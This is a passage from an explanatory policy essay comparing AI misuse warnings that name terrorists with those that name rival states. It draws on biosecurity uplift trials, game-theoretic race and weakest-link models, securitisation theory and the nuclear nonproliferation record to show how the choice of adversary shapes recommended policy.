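# Terrorists or Rival States: Which Adversary AI Misuse Warnings Name, and What Follows for Policy

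## What an AI misuse warning is and whom it can name

For most of a decade, researchers, companies and governments have warned that people will use artificial intelligence to do deliberate harm, such as breaking into computers, running frauds, spreading propaganda or building weapons. These warnings usually include some idea of who the culprit would be. When the culprit is a terrorist, a criminal or a lone attacker, the advice is usually to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, with rival governments working together to do so. When the culprit is a hostile state, for Americans mostly China and for Europeans often Russia, the advice is usually to stay ahead of that state and limit what it can buy. Both kinds of warning can rest on the same facts about what AI systems can do.

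### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse means people's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) excludes accidents and incompetent use because they lack that intention. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers anything people do with the aim of making individuals, groups or a whole society less secure.

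The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A con artist who has a chatbot write a thousand fraudulent emails is misusing it, even though it works as intended. If the chatbot invents a dosage for a patient, it has malfunctioned. Malfunctions also include loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market, come from widespread ordinary use. Only misuse involves someone who intends harm, so only a warning about misuse raises the question of who that is.

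Anderljung and Hazell call misuse a contentious and political concept because what counts as harm depends on values. They count the Chinese government's use of face recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghur population as misuse, while Beijing presents its measures in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created, wrote in its *Final Report* (2021) of competitors developing AI for "military and other malign uses". In the same report, the commission judged that well-tested AI weapons under human authority could comply with the laws of war, and that the Pentagon's procedures would keep American ones lawful. A warning about a rival's misuse may therefore cover conduct that the warner's own government regards as normal defence.

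### The possible adversaries

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government. *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021), a Brookings Institution paper, covers non-state actors ranging from individuals and loose hacking collectives such as Anonymous to drug cartels, terrorist groups, insurgents and militias. A rival state is a government that another government treats as a strategic opponent. Proxies are groups that attack on a state's behalf or under its protection.

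| Adversary | Resources | Usual aims | Openness to deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Own savings and skills | Grievance, notoriety, ideology | Low if the person expects to die or to stay anonymous |
| Terrorist group | Members, money, sometimes territory; seldom many scientists | Political change through fear | Some, where leaders hold territory or depend on supporters |
| Criminal group | Money and technical skill | Profit | Fair: arrests and seizures cut into profit, and mass killing earns nothing |
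| State | Laboratories, scientists, armed forces, spies | Military advantage, influence abroad, control at home | Highest: a government has territory, trade and its own survival to lose |
| State-backed proxy | Own skills plus a sponsor's money or shelter | The sponsor's aims, often mixed with its own | Depends on tracing the attack to the sponsor |

Deterrence means threatening punishment heavy enough to put an attacker off. It works only if the defender can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. For biological attacks, ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but will mostly fail against a state programme, which other governments have to deter instead.

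Cheap commercial technology has narrowed the gap in resources between states and non-state groups. Kreps reports that the Islamic State group flew about 300 drone missions over Mosul in one month, a third of them armed strikes, using small quadcopters that cost about $650 each. Proxies make it harder still to separate the two kinds of adversary. Kreps writes that non-state groups carry out most cyberattacks, and that some do so for a state that wants to hide its involvement. A victim who traces an intrusion to a hacking gang may not know whether it is a case for the police or the foreign ministry. Kreps's list of legal responses also covers the government that sponsors or tolerates the gang, and includes requests for prosecution and economic sanctions.

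### What AI adds, and the policies on offer

Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that an AI system gives someone beyond what they could do without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group of people a model and a comparison group only the internet, and setting both the same task. Uplift depends on what the person could already do. A model that explains textbook virology well may greatly help a philosophy graduate but add nothing for a government laboratory. A tool that designs new proteins might help only the laboratory.

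How far a capability spreads depends partly on how developers release it. An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Its developer cannot recall it or watch what people do with it, and users can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Even when a developer keeps a model's parameters secret, another developer can copy some of its ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

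Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear diplomacy, is policy meant to stop a dangerous capability from reaching more holders. Kreps thought nuclear weapons were easier to contain because only a rich and capable state could build them, whereas companies and universities develop most AI, and some of it is open source. Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. For AI, these mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. They can slow a country's AI development, but they do little to stop an individual who needs only a website and a password to use an AI model.

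Racing means speeding up AI development, with less caution, to be ahead of a rival. Brundage and colleagues left races out of their study because competitors can lower safety standards without any of them being malicious. A government that races to prevent a rival's misuse is therefore accepting a different kind of danger.

### One finding, written up twice

Biological weapons show most clearly how the choice of adversary changes a warning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. Without a teacher or written protocol, participants had 39 sessions over eight weeks to work out how to grow cells, assemble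 DNA and produce a harmless virus that stood in for a pathogen.

Only 5.2% of the people with models and 6.6% of those without managed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which is also consistent with no effect.

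The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Bad advice from the models explains some of the difference between the laboratory and computer results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the 2025 models were often wrong, for instance about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

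A fair summary is that a model can guide a novice through part of making a pathogen. An invented warning about terrorists might put it like this:

> A person with no training can now get part of the way to making a virus by learning from a chatbot. A small group that wants to kill thousands may no longer have to recruit a microbiologist. AI companies should block requests for such help, and sellers of synthetic DNA should check their orders and customers. Every government with an AI industry, including China's, should hold its companies to the same rules, because the group will go wherever the checks are weakest.

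An equally invented warning about a rival state might begin from the same sentence:

> A chatbot can now take a beginner through steps that used to require a trained microbiologist. Our rival has thousands of trained microbiologists, and we suspect it of running a weapons programme. A chatbot that helps a beginner a little will help that programme more. We should keep our best chips and models from our rival, stay ahead of it, stock vaccines, and make clear to its leaders how we would respond to an attack.

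Company safety teams, DNA suppliers, health ministries and foreign governments, including China's, can act on the first text, and its plan is incomplete unless China takes part. The second text is for defence and intelligence officials and the legislators who fund them, and the rival appears in it only as a target.

The threat from terrorists becomes urgent on the day a model with this ability is available to anyone, especially as open weights, because no company can refuse the request after that. The urgency of a rival state's threat depends on the gap between the two countries, so it grows with each advance the rival makes, and no single date settles it. Some remedies, such as vaccines and disease surveillance, help in both cases. Others conflict, since the first text calls for shared safety rules with a government to which the second would deny technology.

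The trial supports the first text more directly, since it measured novices. Applying it to the second requires assuming that a model that helps beginners will help experts at least as much, and it may not if a state's scientists already know what the model could tell them. Experts may gain in other ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, says that AI could help non-experts make existing weapons and help experts make more novel ones. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for biological research with potential weapons applications. Bengio and colleagues leave open who gains most, and add that data on states' use of AI in this area is often classified.

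The warning about terrorists also has a weak point. Hardly any participants in the trial finished, with or without a model, and a group that completes only some of the steps has no weapon. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, find little reassurance in this because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

### How to tell which adversary a warning is about

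The two invented texts differ in who the writer thinks will do the harm, who should respond, and what the response should be. Real documents can be compared on the same three points. The first writer expects harm from a small group and wants companies and governments to limit access together. The second expects harm from a foreign state and wants their own government to hold a technological lead, backed by the threat of retaliation.

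A count of how often a document contains "China" or "terrorist" doesn't distinguish culprits from partners, though it would be quicker. Kreps repeatedly mentions China as a pioneer of military AI, an exporter of drones and a research partner of Russia, but the culprits in the paper are militants, hackers and cartels. Bengio and colleagues list China among the countries whose nominees advised them. The opposite mistake is possible with the summary of the NSCAI report, which names "rogue states, terrorists, and criminals" as users of cheap AI, although the commission's plans for chips, talent and research funding are about competition with China.

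Many writers refer only to "malicious actors". It is safest to class such a text as naming nobody, then check whether its answers to the other two questions suggest an adversary. Chip controls on one country imply a state, even if the writer doesn't name it. Screening DNA orders suggests a small group, since a government with its own laboratories can make its own DNA. Some measures fit either kind of adversary. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI companies check their users against lists of scammers and potential terrorists, or against the US Entity List, a register of foreign organisations under American trade restrictions.

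A warning that mentions only the skill required gives a weaker hint about which adversary it means. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warns that AI is lowering the expertise required for biological misuse, without mentioning who would take advantage. States can hire experts, so the wording suggests non-state actors more than states. A careful tally would still count the paper separately from documents that name terrorists outright.

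### Before 2023

The main texts from before 2023 already differed on all three questions. Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors who drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, named no single enemy. Their scenarios include ransomware gangs in eastern Europe, an unknown assassin who hides a bomb in an office-cleaning robot, and surveillance by authoritarian states. They advise policymakers and AI researchers to work together, take the technology's dual uses seriously, borrow from computer security, and bring in more kinds of expert. Kreps named non-state actors but doubted that bans or treaties would bind people outside them. She preferred software that keeps commercial drones away from places such as military bases, norms among democracies, and more money for science and engineering. As a source of that money she pointed to a $190 billion Senate bill to strengthen American technology, a remedy that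 fits warnings about China better. The NSCAI named China as the main rival. It called on the White House and Congress to raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. But it also wanted Washington to seek a commitment from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the US government imposed wide-ranging controls on AI chips bound for China, which Anderljung and Hazell describe as a response to what Washington considered Chinese misuse, such as domestic surveillance.

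## Why each adversary points to a different policy

A government that fears terrorists wants every country with capable AI, including its rivals, to have careful safeguards, because weak ones anywhere are a danger to it. If it fears a rival state instead, it worries about the gap between the two countries, and its own caution may help the rival. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference easier to see. The payoffs in the worked examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

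### Terrorists and the weakest safeguards

Someone who wants help with an attack can ask many AI systems and needs only one to comply. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Chan calls this search for the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage". Switching takes little more than a new account or a download. One company's refusal therefore protects people only if every other company with a comparable model also refuses.

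Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) defines this as a good for which the smallest individual contribution sets the amount that everybody gets.

Suppose two states have AI industries and each chooses strict or lax safeguards. Each would lose 100 in a terrorist attack. The probability of an attack is 0.05 if both are strict and 0.20 otherwise, because attackers will use whichever country's systems are lax. Strict safeguards cost a state 5 in enforcement and lost business. If both are strict, each expects to lose 5 from attacks (0.05 × 100) and 5 from the safeguards. The table gives a state's own payoff.

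| | Other state strict | Other state lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Own safeguards strict** | −10 | −25 |
| **Own safeguards lax** | −20 | −20 |

If the other state is strict, a state does better by being strict (−10) than lax (−20). If the other state is lax, safeguards stop nobody and lower its payoff by 5, so it does better by being lax (−20) than strict (−25). Joint strictness and joint laxity are therefore both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both states prefer joint strictness, but each may doubt that the other will be strict. Here, a state should be strict if it thinks the chance that the other will be strict is above one in three. Common rules and inspections raise that confidence, which is why warnings about terrorists tend to recommend them.

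The more suppliers there are, the harder it is for a state to be confident that all the others are strict. If it believes that each of nine others is 90% likely to be strict, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine are strict is only 39%, barely enough to justify its own safeguards. With eleven others the chance is 31%, and the state does better to be lax. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, accordingly thinks that if only Washington and Beijing reached an agreement, attackers could still use the least regulated systems elsewhere.

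The example also assumes that one lax country gives attackers everything they need. If each country's industry instead has some useful tools that the other lacks, a single lax state might raise the probability of attack only to 0.12. Each state then does better by being strict, whether the other is strict (−10 against −12) or lax (−17 against −20). If a single lax state raises the probability only to 0.08, a state would rather be lax when its neighbour is strict, because it then loses 8 instead of 10. The trust problem appears only when one lax supplier is nearly as useful to an attacker as two. Capable open-weight models make that more likely, because attackers in any country can run them.

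Hirshleifer found that, compared with the usual rule where contributions add up, people undersupply a public good less under a weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone, and more under a best-shot rule, where the largest does. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern of free riding in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, where players contributed in turn. The distinction is useful, though laboratory players are a loose guide to governments. Safeguards on AI models are close to a weakest-link good. A vaccine or a repair for a software flaw is closer to a best-shot good, since one country's discovery can protect the rest, and each government may wait for another to pay for it.

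### Rival states and the lead

Now suppose that the two states fear each other, and that each can either race to develop AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each gets −8, because racing is expensive and haste causes accidents. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −20.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −20 |
| **Race** | 10 | −8 |

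Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (10 rather than 0) or races (−8 rather than −20). Both therefore race and end up at −8, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 10 by racing. Promises of restraint help only if inspectors can catch cheating and someone can impose a penalty larger than the gain from it.

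The usual recommendations follow from the table. If mutual restraint is out of reach, the best remaining outcome is to race while the rival cannot, which is worth 10 instead of −8. Export controls on chips are an attempt to make the rival unable to race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, uses the same division, treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

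Most later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

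The model's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams at full enmity (e = 1) with μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to catch up. A leader that sees a rival close behind also cuts safety, to a level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 therefore leaves safety at 0.5.

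Halving the enmity lowers the 42% to 23%, and having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%. Enmity is also the factor that a warning about a hostile state is most likely to increase. The effect of information has exceptions, even in this model. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to hurry when they discover they are close. The distance between competitors also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races. When the rivalry is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

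Sharing information to cooperate against terrorists is difficult because a developer that warns others about a dangerous capability also reveals something about its own progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a hazard. Defenders use the proof to protect themselves, but a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. If laboratories with such proof are likely enough to be ahead, the competitor sometimes speeds up even though the confirmed hazard makes haste more dangerous. Advanced laboratories lose more when a competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often than less advanced ones.

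When the competitor accelerates only some of the time, paying laboratories to report hazards produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to prompt the competitor to accelerate. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon widened its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Voluntary warnings still reduce overall risk in Ding's model if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too.

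### When both adversaries matter

Governments face terrorists and rival states at the same time, and safeguards may slow down the state that adopts them. Suppose that in the terrorist example, a state that is lax alone also gains a lead over the other. Its payoff is now −20 plus the value of the lead, compared with −10 for staying strict. If the lead is worth more than 10, the states will no longer both stay strict. With a lead worth 15, a state that is lax alone gets −5, so both become lax and end up at −20, twice the loss they would have had if both had stayed strict.

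Smaller leads also discourage strictness. Suppose that the state left behind loses as much as the other gains. Without a lead at stake, a state needs to be one-third sure that its partner will be strict before strictness is worthwhile. With a lead worth 4 it needs to be 60% sure, and with a lead worth 7 it needs to be 80% sure. The danger from terrorists is the same in all these cases, so persuading a government that an AI lead is very valuable weakens the case for shared safeguards even if its view of terrorists doesn't change. Persuading governments that an attack would be more harmful can strengthen the case. If the harm to each state would be 200 instead of 100, the lead has to be worth more than 25 before a state does better by cheating.

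*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches the same policy split with a more general model. In it, two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first, but if one accelerates alone, the other's chance drops to x. Accelerating alone is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If either country accelerates, however, both lose c, which covers loss of control, war between great powers, and misuse, including by non-experts who make weapons of mass destruction.

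If A is 100, B is 50 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 50, or 10. If the shared loss is below 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 10, the race is stable when both sides are cautious and also when both rush, as in the terrorist example. Misuse by terrorists is therefore one risk that could turn a race into a problem of trust. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes to a similar conclusion. In its simplest game, the United States and China sabotage each other, but adding the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment or proliferation can create conditions for cooperation.

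Time also matters. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries collect returns in every round until AGI arrives. Call the chance that it does not arrive in a given round p, each country's return per round when both are careful C, and the return to a country that accelerates alone F. If countries stick to one strategy throughout, joint caution is stable when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

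Suppose that accelerating alone is worth 10 and the shared loss is 4. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to yield only 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 6 more. This is hard to achieve, because a country that accelerates might well gain more in the meantime. The countries can relax the condition by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. When AGI is distant, joint caution then only has to yield more per round than joint haste. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges agreements by how much the first state to break one would improve its chance of winning the race. In the merged example, an agreement can survive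 if it keeps this head start below 10.

Several writers think that even a race between rivals is a trust dilemma from the start. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the winner of a race to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) would gain a decisive military advantage, the race itself invites war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so the United States would be safer cooperating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives each country 5 if neither races. A country that races alone gets 3 and the other gets 0, so neither gains by racing when the other holds back. The disagreement is mostly about whether the race also harms the state that wins it. The rival example above assumes that racing alone is a clear gain, and its conclusion depends on that assumption.

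States may also differ in strength, which both invented examples leave out. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a state that pauses avoids all risk and that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad the catastrophe would be, both states may pause, both may race, or they may face a trust dilemma. In a fourth case, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. The catastrophe they model is loss of control over superintelligence, but safeguards against misuse could produce the same split, with a trailing state keeping its safeguards weak to catch up.

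A race may not be a dilemma until its risks are large enough. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice has the higher payoff in every round. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster at the end. Mutual safety is therefore the better result only when the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. In the experiment, players who fell behind became more reckless.

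### How a warning changes the payoffs

Governments estimate these payoffs from intelligence, expert advice and public argument, which includes warnings. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1997), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the best-known account of how such warnings work. It uses the term securitisation for presenting an issue as an urgent threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures, such as suspending ordinary rules or acting in secret. The speaker is often a government official, and the government can defend these measures only if the audience accepts the claim. The theory explains how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. It does not settle whether the danger is real, since a speaker can also securitise a genuine threat.

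AI warnings about terrorists usually present the public as the potential victim, and the public in a rival country is just as exposed to a pandemic. Warnings about a rival state present the nation's own security or independence as at risk. If the audience accepts that, losing the lead seems worse, which in the merged example raises the value of the lead towards the point where shared safeguards fail.

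Warnings about terrorists can also lead to exceptional measures. A government might monitor what people ask chatbots, keep secret lists of suspect users or require licences to publish research. A warning about a rival might instead justify emergency subsidies, trade bans or exemptions from safety rules. Later scholars of securitisation, often grouped as the Paris School, added that routine administration and surveillance can turn an issue into a security matter without any dramatic speech, so the daily work of a licensing office can matter as much as a president's warning.

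### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons allow a rough historical test, because governments have feared both hostile states and terrorists with the bomb. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the weapons. This fits the merged example, in which rivals can share rules once neither expects to win much by breaking them.

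Although the treaty was mainly about states, Zheng argues that it restricted terrorists indirectly, through controls on materials, legal duties for governments and a consensus among major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

That consensus produced more direct agreements after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted running a network that had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In April the UN Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, voted unanimously for Resolution 1540, which forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to pass laws and control its materials and exports. In July 2006 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership for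 securing materials, sharing information and practising responses. China was one of the first members.

These agreements support the link between fear of terrorists and cooperation among rivals, but neither agreement required Washington or Moscow to give up a warhead, so almost no military advantage was at stake. AI safeguards may be harder to agree on if they slow the development of systems that armies also want. The cooperation also depended on tolerable relations between the governments. Russia stayed away from the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit in Washington after relations had collapsed over Ukraine, even though the danger from terrorists remained.

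The case for invading Iraq combined the two adversaries. The Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons, was seeking nuclear ones, and might give such weapons to terrorists. Governments already deterred hostile states by threatening retaliation, and kept weapons from terrorists by guarding materials. Neither policy seemed adequate if a state supplied the weapon and untraceable terrorists delivered it, so preventive war could look like the only safe choice.

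The evidence for the combined threat was poor. In October 2002 the CIA told Congress that Iraq appeared to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States, and would probably be less restrained if it thought an American attack was inevitable. That assessment suggests deterrence was working. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Iraq had worked with al-Qaeda on attacks against the United States. The administration had other reasons for war, so the combined threat alone cannot explain it. But combining the threats let the administration use fear of terrorists, which had brought rivals together elsewhere, to argue for attacking a state.

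### Where the link between adversary and policy fails

Fear of a rival does not always lead to racing. The United States and the Soviet Union named each other as the main enemy for decades and still signed treaties limiting their missiles. They dealt with each other year after year, could observe many of each other's weapons, and could retaliate against a breach. Restraint is possible in a repeated race under roughly these conditions.

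Export controls can serve either aim. Resolution 1540 requires them in order to keep weapons from terrorists, whereas the American chip controls of 2022 were aimed at China. Who can still get a licence helps show which aim a control serves. Controls against terrorists can allow sales to a rival's universities and companies if they guard the technology well, but controls meant to preserve a lead would refuse those buyers however careful they were. Some plans combine the two aims. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which participating countries regulate their own most advanced AI and share its benefits, but jointly restrict essential supplies to countries that stay out.

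States can also sponsor terrorists. The obvious remedy is to deter the sponsor, but that requires convincing evidence of its role, and Iraq showed the danger of acting on weak evidence. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian adds that AI models, skilled people and cloud computing move between governments, companies and private users, so promises between states cannot cover every route to misuse.

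Even a government that cares only about terrorists may decide it needs a lead in AI. Its companies would see dangerous capabilities first and could decide whether to release them, and its control over chips or models would give it influence over other countries' rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) pairs nonproliferation with American competitiveness. Other states may see such a lead as the threat, much as Moscow saw the American nuclear monopoly. A think tank's assessment of the AGI race, CNAS (2026), expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and advises American officials to manage both.

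A lead may also not last long enough to control the spread. Hatz cites Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained key ideas despite wartime secrecy. Ord expects an AI project with the same security would leak at a similar rate, which would keep its rivals close behind and leave little time for safety work.

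## The case for warning about terrorists and other non-state actors

Mass killing requires both the desire and the ability to do it, and few people have both. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei builds on this point to argue in detail for fearing individuals and small groups. He reasons that anyone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill thousands of people but lacks the skill and discipline. If an AI model can coach the loner through every step over weeks or months, skill is no longer a barrier.

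This argument holds only if AI helps people with the least expertise most, and there is little direct evidence that it does. In the laboratory trial described earlier, Hong and colleagues tested whether how much a model helped participants grow cells depended on their prior knowledge of biology, and found no clear sign that it did (p = 0.27). But most participants were beginners, so the trial could not compare novices with trained scientists.

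Amodei's most specific warning is about people with some training. He thinks models without safeguards may be close to guiding someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of making a weapon. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested to him that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from a controlled trial. Terrorist groups attract people with this kind of education. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center in September 2026, cites research by Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, who found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among university-educated militants.

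Threats of punishment have little effect on attackers who expect to die or to stay anonymous, so a defender has to stop every attempt. A motive for killing as many people as possible, Amodei writes, "only has to materialize once". When n people each have an independent probability p of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that 1,000 people want to cause a pandemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of a successful attack that year is about 1%. If AI triples each person's chance and makes ten times as many people able to try, the chance of a successful attack rises to about 26%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the risk depends on how many people could attempt an attack as well as on how much a model helps each of them.

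Amodei doubts that defences can do much once a contagious agent is loose, because it spreads by itself while health services have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations. Every country is therefore a potential victim. He is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but sees preventing bioterrorism as a possible exception, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

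The history of terrorism gives some reason to doubt these warnings. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* counts 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. Bergen recalls that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet killed only 13 people when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. At its height the Islamic State controlled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only weak mustard gas. Bergen nevertheless thinks that AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that stopped these groups. Past attacks can't settle whether that is right, because the attackers didn't have AI.

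Amodei thinks the best objection to his own case is that few people may want to carry out a biological attack. It may infect the attacker, it is hard to direct at chosen victims, and it takes months of laboratory work, for which few disturbed people have the patience. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the capability becomes widespread. But he calls lack of motive flimsy protection, because motives change and committed terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, are willing to prepare for a long time.

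### What Amodei told the Senate in 2023

Amodei had made an earlier version of this case to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They found that AI systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon that Google and textbooks leave out, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, which "could greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large attack.

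That period ended in July 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from that September, reports that leading models can now accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. The forecast looks largely right about the guidance models can give, but its claim about what beginners can do with that guidance remains unproven after the laboratory trial.

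Amodei's first recommendation was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the trained models on companies' servers. This would maintain the American lead and keep the technology from "bad actors". He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release and money for research into better tests. The top priority for testing would be national security risks such as biological misuse. Explaining why Anthropic built AI at all, he said that if the United States gave up the technology, it would pass to adversaries who do not share American values.

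Amodei's written testimony is a mixed warning. It names neither terrorists nor China, and the culprits it describes could be anyone. It calls for the United States to respond, with remedies that include keeping a national lead but no agreement with rivals. Safety tests bear directly on what an American model would tell a terrorist, while chip controls are meant to make those tests easier to adopt. Amodei thought that strict tests might slow American companies substantially, and that a secure supply chain would give the country "breathing room" to impose the tests without losing its lead.

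According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, responded by calling for a new regulator that would also research countermeasures. Yoshua Bengio, who testified, urged the United States to do this research with allies, partly in case one of the governments involved stopped being democratic.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua essays

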